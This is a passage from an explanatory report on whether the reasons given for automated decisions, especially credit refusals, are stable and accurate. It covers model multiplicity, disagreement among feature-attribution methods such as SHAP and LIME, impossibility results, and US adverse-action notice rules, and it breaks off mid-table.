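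A tester can also use the set to check whether any good model could do without an input. For each model, the tester shuffles the input's values across cases and divides the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means that the input made no difference. The smallest and largest ratios across the set show the least and the most that a good model can rely on the input. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents an algorithm that lists every good small tree for a dataset, so a tester can calculate this range directly. In the lender's case, a good model can almost ignore either debt or credit use, but not both. "Heavy card borrowing," which covers both, would therefore be a more stable factor than either input alone.

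Rudin and colleagues applied the scrambling test to four of the models they had trained on FICO's data. The table shows the ratio for three inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
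| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Credit use is the most important of the three inputs for logistic regression but makes no difference to the two-layer model. The two-layer model relies most on recent inquiries, yet scrambling them raises its loss by only 8%. This model is fully interpretable, but an accurate notice could still mislead if it implied that one or two inputs largely determined the model's predictions.

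Choices made before training have similar effects. Courts that want to predict whether defendants will return for trial have no outcome for those they kept in jail. Developers must decide how to fill in the missing outcomes, and every option rests on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found that this decision could matter at least as much as the choice of model, and that it changed how the models reached their predictions.

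### How often the stated reasons change

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) made the most direct measurement for credit and insurance in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. On each of three public datasets, they trained 100 copies of the best-performing model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. They also collected the best 36 of 1,224 models of different types and settings. They then ranked the inputs for 1,000 people with Shapley values, an attribution method, and compared every pair of models in each group.

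Copies that differed only in their seed had different top three factors in 36% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and reference point. In the mixed group, this rose to 60% to 84%. Sometimes one of the top five factors raised a person's risk in one model and lowered it in the other. This happened in 1% to 20% of comparisons between copies and in 20% to 63% in the mixed group.

The first set of figures somewhat overstates the problem for refusal notices, because replacing one factor out of three counts as a disagreement, and the lists include factors in the applicant's favour, which a notice would leave out. The contradictions are harder to discount. A lender also couldn't find the unstable cases by looking for uncertain predictions, because on two of the three datasets, how much the models agreed on someone's risk had almost no relationship to how much they agreed on the reasons.

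*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models only on cases where they made the same prediction. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and made 93,510 pairwise comparisons. In 35% of them, the two models' rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5, and in 77%, at least one of the top three factors differed. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom XGBoost and logistic regression both rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

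Logistic regression averaged 79% accuracy in that study and XGBoost 83%, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in quality. In a smaller comparison that included neural networks, pairs of networks disagreed substantially on the ranking in 34% of cases, compared with 10% for pairs of tree models and 7% for pairs of linear models. Copies of XGBoost with different seeds agreed perfectly in the study, but this is weak evidence of stability because the seed changes almost nothing under XGBoost's default settings.

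In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness per group: the starting weights, the order of the data, or which units were temporarily switched off during training. On the three tabular datasets, the networks' most important inputs generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. On the two image datasets, the three sources differed less in their effect. The tasks included recognising spoken letters and handwritten digits, so the exact overlaps may not carry over to hiring or lending, but every ordinary training run begins with random weights.

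### The model in use and the next one

A company can reply that the law concerns the model that made the decision, not others it might have used. If the lender runs model A, debt does contribute 1.8 points, and the existence of model B doesn't make that false. Similarly, two loan officers might refuse the same application for different reasons and each report their own truthfully. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" supports this reading. For a single decision by a model that the company has kept on file, the reply seems right to me as far as accuracy is concerned.

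This reply does not settle whether the company chose the model for good reasons. A lender with several equally accurate models could pick the one whose stated factors look most acceptable, and applicants could not tell this from a notice about the chosen model. The reply is also less helpful to people who act on a notice and reapply, because the lender may by then have replaced model A with model B. Brunet and colleagues warn that, without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use, explanations "may be of very little value" or even harm the people who receive them.

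Retraining should change a published list for a whole system less than it changes the reasons given to individual users. In the tests on FICO's data, the scrambling ratios for each type of model had standard errors of 0.02 or less across five splits of the data, even though the ratios differed greatly between types. A platform that retrains the same type of model on similar data might therefore keep roughly the same list of main parameters, but one that switches to a new type would have to check its list again. These figures don't cover neural networks, whose rankings varied most in Thackshanaramana's comparison.

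Companies can reduce the instability. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that averaging several models brought their explanations closer together. Thackshanaramana proposes training several models and measuring how well their rankings agree for each person. When the average correlation was above 0.7, the explanation held for a further model 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. A lender could send people whose correlation was below 0.5 to a human reviewer. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes fixing the list of concepts and the reference point across all training runs. Explanations from different versions would then use the same concepts, but each concept's share could still change.

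Tabular foundation models change what counts as retraining. The lender never trains the network, so its random seeds no longer matter, but each prediction depends on the table of past loans the lender supplies. Adding last month's loans can change which inputs matter even if every weight stays the same. The vendor may also replace the network. The report on TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September. To keep its stated factors accurate, a lender would have to record both the version of the network and the exact table used for each decision.

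## Do methods that rank a model's inputs agree?

A lender that has kept the exact model and data behind a refusal still has to work out which inputs mattered. If the model is a list of three rules, the lender can read the rules to find out, but for a neural network it needs a feature attribution method to rank the inputs. Several of these methods are in common use, and they often give different rankings for the same model and person.

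### How the methods work

Let f(x) be the model's output for an applicant x, and let r be the reference point. The simplest method removes one input at a time. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the tester replaces the applicant's value for input j with the reference value and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with input j set to rⱼ).

The gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, measures how fast the output would change if one of the applicant's inputs changed slightly. It needs no reference point. Two common variants are gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the applicant's value for that input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many points scattered around the applicant.

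LIME builds a simple imitation of the model near one case. It creates many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then finds the weighted sum

g(z) = k + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

that best reproduces the model's outputs on those copies, usually with a penalty that keeps the formula short. The coefficient wⱼ is the score for input j. The copies are random, so a second run can give different scores, a weakness that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, also notes.

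Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the inputs switch one at a time from their reference values to the applicant's values. Each input gets credit for the change in output when it switches. That change can depend on which inputs switched earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula

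φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs switch before j. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of the popular SHAP method, estimates the values from a sample of sets.

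Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, in a straight line from the reference point to the applicant, and averages the slope along the way:

(xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + t(x − r)) dt.

In practice, a computer adds up the slopes at a limited number of steps; *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 50. The scores from Shapley values and from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference. The other methods don't have this property in general.

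### One applicant, three sets of scores

Suppose a lender's risk score is f = 3a + 4bc, where a stands for missed payments, b for heavy debts and c for an irregular income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Heavy debts and an irregular income raise the score only in combination. An applicant with all three problems, (1, 1, 1), scores 7. The reference point, an applicant with none of them, (0, 0, 0), scores 0.

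| Method | Question | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | How far would the score fall if the applicant had only this problem fixed? | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient at the applicant | How steeply does the score respond to a tiny change? | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values | How does the gap of 7 divide up, averaged over all orders of switching? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | How does the gap of 7 divide up if all inputs move together? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
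| Adding one input | How far would this problem alone raise the reference score? | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the Shapley values, a adds 3 whenever it switches, while b adds 4 if c has already switched and nothing otherwise. The same rule applies to c, and b and c each come first in half of the orders, so each gets 2. For integrated gradients, the slope for b is 4c, which rises from 0 to 4 along the line and averages 2.

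Missed payments are therefore the most important factor according to Shapley values and integrated gradients, and the least important according to removal and the gradient. All four calculations are correct, because they measure different things, but the difference would matter to the applicant. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 3.5, fixing only the missed payments would leave a score of 4 and lead to another refusal, while fixing either of the other problems would lower the score to 3.

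LIME can produce either ranking, depending on a technical setting that controls how it makes the copies. Suppose each copy keeps each of the applicant's values with probability p and otherwise takes the reference value. If all copies count equally and there is no penalty for length, then in the best-fitting formula the coefficient of a is 3 and the coefficients of b and c are both 4p. Missed payments therefore rank first if p is 0.5, while debts and income rank first if p is above 0.75.

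All of this disagreement comes from the interaction between b and c. If the model were 3a + 2b + 2c, every method in the table would give 3, 2 and 2. In the earlier scorecard, which had no interactions, only the choice of reference point could change the order. Here, every row that uses a reference point uses the same one.

Disclosure laws rarely specify which of these questions a company must answer. The counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested is closest to removing one input. A notice explaining why someone fell short of approved applicants is closer to dividing the gap between them among the model's inputs.

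### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often these methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten inputs, their order, and whether each input pushed the prediction up or down. Nearly all thought the scores were not comparable across methods.

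The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

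They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on four datasets. Two were tables. The COMPAS data covers 4,937 defendants and has seven inputs, and the German Credit data covers 1,000 loan applicants and has twenty. The other two datasets contained news sentences and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

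On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so their rankings ran partly in opposite directions. The methods seemed to do better on feature agreement, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists would share 71% of their inputs on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data, which has more inputs to rank.

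The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Much of this follows from the formulas. In a model that is just a weighted sum, the gradient returns each input's coefficient, while integrated gradients multiplies that coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. If debt has a large coefficient and the reference value is the average, an applicant with exactly average debt would get a high score for debt from the gradient but zero from integrated gradients.

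The methods agreed least on text. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both lists. In photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, such as the outline of an object, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. This suggests that methods may agree more on broad factors than on fine ones, although the gap could also reflect differences between the methods themselves.

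In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. In about a third of cases, their reason was that one method was inherently better, for example because its theory was stronger or its paper more recent. In another third, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor basis for a disclosure, because a model may rely on factors its developers did not expect, and choosing this way would leave those factors out.

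Krishna and colleagues report responses from only 14 people about how they resolve disagreements between explanations in their daily work. Half used arbitrary personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and another 36% had no way to choose. The remaining 14% suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### Tests with a known answer

Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, if any, because the correct attribution for a real model isn't known. *XAI-Units* (2025) tested methods on small models built so that the correct attribution was known. Every method did well on the simplest models, which gave each input a weight. The methods diverged on models in which one input could cancel another. Gradient-based methods often gave both inputs a score of zero, and methods that fit a linear approximation to the model, such as LIME, also struggled. Shapley values estimated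 by sampling were among the most accurate.

Gradient methods can assign zero to the input that caused a rejection. Suppose a hiring score is max(0, p − 2q), where p is 1 if the candidate has a strong reference and q is 1 if the candidate's licence has lapsed. A candidate with both scores 0, because p − 2q is −1. A slight change to either input leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero for both. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) also gives zero for both, because p − 2q is negative along the whole path. Yet without the lapsed licence the score would have been 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the reference and −0.5 for the lapsed licence, which shows that the licence counted against the candidate.

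Other tests have measured how far the scores move for reasons unrelated to the applicant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME repeatedly on unchanged cases to measure their random noise, and then grouped people's ages into bands. The score for age moved by more than the noise in all six test conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. Banding may have affected LIME's scores less, or LIME's noise may have hidden the effect. The predicted category changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but a large majority received a materially different SHAP score. Most of these people would therefore get the same decision with a different account of how much their age mattered, although the scores should move somewhat because banding changes the information the model receives.

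### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone can use attribution scores to work out how a model would respond if an input changed. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the reference point or points. It is linear if an input's score depends only on that input's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

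A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the reference value be 0 and the applicant's value 1, and compare two models:

- Model A rises steadily, so f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls, reaching 1 at the applicant and continuing to fall beyond.

A complete method must give the input a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 for both models. But a slight increase in the input would raise model A's output and lower model B's, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which way the output will move.

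The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant, that some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Now take any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the score. Let s₁ be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and s₂ its lowest chance across all models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

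s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

This result covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that scores are misleading for the models companies train, which may be much smoother than model B. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method did well on images.

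Reliable answers are still possible in several cases despite the theorem. If the model is a weighted sum, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable by definition. And anyone who can run the model can try the change. For ten inputs and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a given sensitivity with over 90% probability and no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one applicant, but they take little computation for most models that work on tables.

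It also leaves open whether the scores measure what they were designed to measure. In the example, the input accounts for a gap of 1 between the applicant and the reference point under either model. A notice that states only this is accurate, but it misleads an applicant who takes it as advice and tries to improve the input, which is a natural way to read a list of reasons for a refusal.

### Reference points and correlated inputs

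The reference point matters for Shapley values as it did for the scorecard. In the example of 3a + 4bc, suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical approved customer who also has heavy debts but has no missed payments and a regular income, (0, 1, 0). Missed payments still get 3, but debts now get 0 because the two people don't differ on them. Irregular income gets the full 4 and becomes the main factor.

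*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with a group of reference cases. In its artificial data, which contain two groups of people, comparing one person with their own group gave almost all the credit to one input, while comparing the same person with everybody gave it to the other. A lender might reasonably compare a self-employed applicant with either other self-employed people or all its customers.

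Correlated inputs raise a separate question: what should stand in for the inputs that have not yet switched? Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three common definitions of v(S), the output when only the inputs in S are known:

- Single reference: give the other inputs the values of one chosen case.
- Interventional: give them the values of many reference cases in turn, regardless of the inputs in S, and average the outputs.
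- Conditional: average the outputs only over cases that match the applicant on the inputs in S.

The interventional and conditional definitions give the same result in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a model's output is D, which is 1 for people with high card debt and 0 for others. The records also contain U, high use of the credit limit, which the model ignores. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. For someone with both, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. The interventional version assigns D all of that 0.5 and U none. The conditional version assigns each 0.25, because knowing U reveals D.

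Conditional values thus give half the credit to an input that plays no part in the calculation. They could still help show whether a model's decisions track a characteristic it doesn't use, such as ethnicity. But they fit badly with a duty to name the factors a lender "actually considered or scored", so interventional values seem the better choice for a refusal notice.

The interventional version has its own problem, because it runs the model on people who don't exist. To calculate v(D), it combines the applicant's high debt with low use of the credit limit, although nobody in the data has both. Günther and colleagues prove that when two inputs always match, models that make the same predictions for every possible person can receive different Shapley values, because the values also depend on combinations that never occur, where the models' predictions can differ.

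When inputs are correlated, retraining can also reorder the factors, as in the earlier case of card debt and credit use. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of such inputs cannot be at once faithful to each model, stable from one training run to the next, and complete, meaning it puts every input in order. If two training runs produce models that rely on income and the debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders, any single ranking of those two inputs must be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

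Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and report a tie where the order isn't settled. This cut reversals to below 1%. A notice could accurately state a tie as "income or debt relative to income". But the average describes a collection of models, and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant.

### When the explainer has something to gain

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of the disclosure laws. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. An engineer looking for a fault can try four methods and learn something from each. But a bank that has refused a loan expects that the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest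 to contest.

The bank can change the reasons it gives, without falsifying anything, by choosing a different attribution method, method settings, reference data or model. To show the effect of the method alone, Bordt and colleagues used different methods to explain one person's result from a model that predicts income from 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large score to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. A bank that uses counterfactuals also has many to choose from. On the German Credit data, a typical complex model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

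Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately design misleading explanations. The argument from opposed interests is more troubling because it applies to companies that follow accepted methods. An outsider who objects to a company's choice of method would have to show that another method is more correct, and Bordt and colleagues think that no single correct answer exists for a complex model.

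They conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. Checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model already requires running the model on chosen cases, and an examiner who can do that can also check for discrimination without the explanation. This seems right for a regulator, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who has one letter and no access to the model. The argument is also weaker where a company has little to gain from giving one reason rather than another. A lender may not care whether a notice mentions debt or credit use, though it would care a great deal about an input that stands in for ethnicity.

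### Simpler models, shorter lists and a fixed method

Methods disagree more in some cases than in others. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, they disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer, so it was strongest for the top few positions. *XALIGN* (2026) also found that methods identified similar leading factors in the German Credit data, including the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. This helps laws that require disclosure of only the main factors. But agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right, and in the example of 3a + 4bc, the top position changes.

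Günther and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect more from explanations of simple models. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the decision alone would allow. SHAP scores are never informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can produce the same scores and make different predictions for everyone else. They become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the depth. Many trees used in practice have such a limit, so a lender could disclose it. However, being informative is a minimum standard, and the result covers only tabular data.

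The same work also applies to counterfactuals, which are other sets of input values that would have led to approval. Naming just any counterfactual can be uninformative for a complex model, but naming the nearest one is informative because the model must then also refuse everyone whose values are closer to the applicant's. Software usually searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

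Developers can also train a network so that attribution methods disagree less about it (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). This could give the bank less room to choose among explanations, but it would still need to check that the explanations the methods agree on are faithful to the network.

A regulator could instead remove the choice by prescribing one method. A rule that named SHAP, for example, would also have to specify the reference data, the treatment of correlated inputs, and the number of samples. That number varies widely in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 altered copies for LIME, while Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 on tabular data. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions, and a regulator could turn a list like this into requirements. Two lenders with the same model and applicant would then give the same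 reasons, apart from any remaining random noise.

Someone would also have to check that companies follow the rule. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. Methods such as LIME describe the model in a small region around each person, so the auditor needs several people in the same region to test the description. The share of cases in each region falls quickly as inputs are added. If cases are spread evenly, a region that covers half the range of each input contains about one case in a thousand with ten inputs and one in a million with twenty. The number of cases needed can be impractically large, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to the model itself. Their proof does not cover SHAP, which does not describe a definite region.

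A fixed method can work well when the regulator knows what it is looking for. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) simulated a regulator that sees a lender's model only through a simple summary based on a few key variables. The lender used more than 500 inputs and data on over 200,000 borrowers. Without any constraint, it would have approved non-minority applicants at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. A constraint based on the variables that best summarised the model overall cut the gap to 0.9 points, and one based on the variables most closely related to differences between the groups cut it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

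The summary left out much of the model, but it was enough to change the lender's behaviour because the regulator had one question and chose the variables to answer it. A refused applicant may want to know why the lender said no, what to change before reapplying, or whether the lender treated them unfairly. A method chosen for one of these purposes can work poorly for the others.

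## How have stated reasons worked in credit, where the duty is oldest?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. According to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress expected the notices to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain a refusal. Congress also expected the notices to help applicants correct mistakes in the information a lender used and learn what to improve before they apply again.

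### What a lender has to say

Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons that "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary on this part of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds details, many of which make the duty less demanding.

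The commentary discourages lists of more than four reasons. It also lets a lender leave out how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But the lender must name a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

Under a stricter rule, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This can conflict with the advice about four reasons. If ten inputs contribute about equally to a model's refusal, the lender must either send a list that the bureau considers unhelpful or justify calling only some of them principal reasons.

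The commentary gives two methods for picking reasons from a credit score. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. The two methods gave different main factors on the hypothetical scorecard. A notice based on either would comply, so more than one set of reasons can be correct for the same applicant and model. Lenders may also use any other method with results "substantially similar to either", but the commentary doesn't define how similar they have to be.

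Both of the listed methods assume that each factor has its own score. SHAP extends the idea to other models, and for some of them it gives the same answer. Suppose a model adds up a separate contribution fⱼ(xⱼ) from each input. If the reference cases are the applicants just above the pass mark, the SHAP value of input j (in the interventional version) is

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ in that group,

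which is the first method exactly. When inputs interact, no separate fⱼ exists. SHAP still produces a ranking, but a lender has no factor-by-factor scores against which to show that the ranking is "substantially similar".

Many lenders combine a score with other checks, and the reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring but a loan officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If the lender automatically refuses applicants because of something such as a past bankruptcy, the notice must give that as the specific reason.

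A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), can give the same applicant a second list. A lender that used a credit score in the refusal must disclose the score and the range of possible scores (Federal Register, 2011). It must also give up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept these key factors in place of the principal reasons for the decision, because they explain only the score. An applicant could truthfully be told that a short credit history lowered her score and that the lender refused her because of her income.

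The FCRA notice exists mainly to alert people to negative information about them. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, they then have 60 days to obtain more details. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* also treats credit notices as part of a wider system for challenging decisions based on inaccurate data. Stated reasons are probably better at helping people find errors than at serving their other purposes. Someone who reads "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment knows something is wrong, whether the lender ranked that reason first or third. But a notice with four reasons would not mention an error that had only the fifth-largest effect.

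### Complexity is no excuse

The CFPB's 2022 circular applied these rules to machine learning. Lenders have the same duty whatever technology they use, and they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau warned that methods that explain a model's decisions afterwards only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The bureau did not say how lenders should do this.

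In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal. The appendix to Regulation B already says that a lender cannot comply by ticking the "closest identifiable factor" if it did not actually use that factor.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau explained that it was withdrawing the documents largely because its new policy was not to issue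 guidance, and it did not dispute their content.

The withdrawal did not change the duty, because circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, as the bureau explains in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The statute and the regulation still require specific and accurate reasons, and the CFPB, state attorneys general and other regulators can all enforce federal consumer finance law. Lenders have lost the clearest official warning about explanation methods, but it is hard to see how they could know their reasons were accurate without some form of validation.

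The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to small-business lending deadlines, special purpose credit programmes and liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations challenged the rollback in court on 29 October 2026. The changes don't remove the duty to give reasons, but they could make the reasons less useful, because an applicant who learns that a lender used a factor that disadvantages a protected group may find that effect harder to challenge.

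### From a score to a sentence

The most detailed public account of how lenders produce these notices is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of Stanford researchers and the non-profit FinRegLab. A lender first identifies the inputs that drove an applicant's score and then translates them into reason codes, the standard phrases for the notice, losing information at each step.

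The lender first attributes the applicant's predicted risk to the model's inputs. It chooses a reference group, calculates how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's predicted risk relative to that group, and keeps the inputs that raised it. The resulting numbers can hide interactions between inputs, such as the one described earlier between heavy debts and an irregular income.

Next, the lender groups related inputs. A traditional model might have a single input for late mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Lenders often group inputs even for traditional models, because applicants learn more from a broad category than from a technical label. But the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a model assigns 3 points of extra risk to each of three late-payment inputs, 6 to credit use, 5 to a short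 credit history, 4 to recent inquiries and 3.5 to income.

| Place in the notice | Lender ranks single inputs | Lender groups inputs, then ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit use (6) | Late payments (9) |
| 2 | Length of credit history (5) | Credit use (6) |
| 3 | Recent inquiries (4) | Length of credit history (5) |
| 4 | Income (3.5) | Recent inquiries (4) |

Late payments are the largest reason in one notice and absent from the other. Grouping can also hide a factor when effects within a category cancel out. If a large mortgage counts 4 points against an applicant and a long record of paying it counts 4 points in their favor, the category "mortgage" scores zero and is left out of the notice.

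The lender then cuts the list to about four reasons. Here the four grouped reasons account for 24 of the 27.5 points, so the cut leaves out little. It leaves out more in a model with hundreds of inputs that each add a fraction of a point.

Finally, the lender chooses a phrase for each reason. It can write its own or use one from Regulation B's sample list. Using the list reduces legal uncertainty and reveals less to competitors. Some sample phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", identify the problem. Others, such as "Length of employment", identify neither the problem nor how far the applicant fell short.

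### Testing the tools on real credit records

Blattner and colleagues also tested how well commercial and free tools carry out the attribution step. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of American consumers. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 inputs, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network on all 652. They then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose default risk, as predicted by XGBoost, was above 10%, the study's cut-off for refusal.

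Five companies used their own tools to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four versions of free software. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools selected the inputs that most raised the applicant's risk. The other two selected the inputs with the largest effect in either direction, so their lists could include inputs that counted in the applicant's favour.

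Nobody knows the correct four inputs for a real model, so the researchers compared the tools' choices with four inputs picked at random. In one test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. In another, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded the change in predicted risk. The table gives averages and groups the XGBoost model and the larger neural network as "complex models".

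| | SHAP, inputs that raised risk | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 4% | 28% | 33% |
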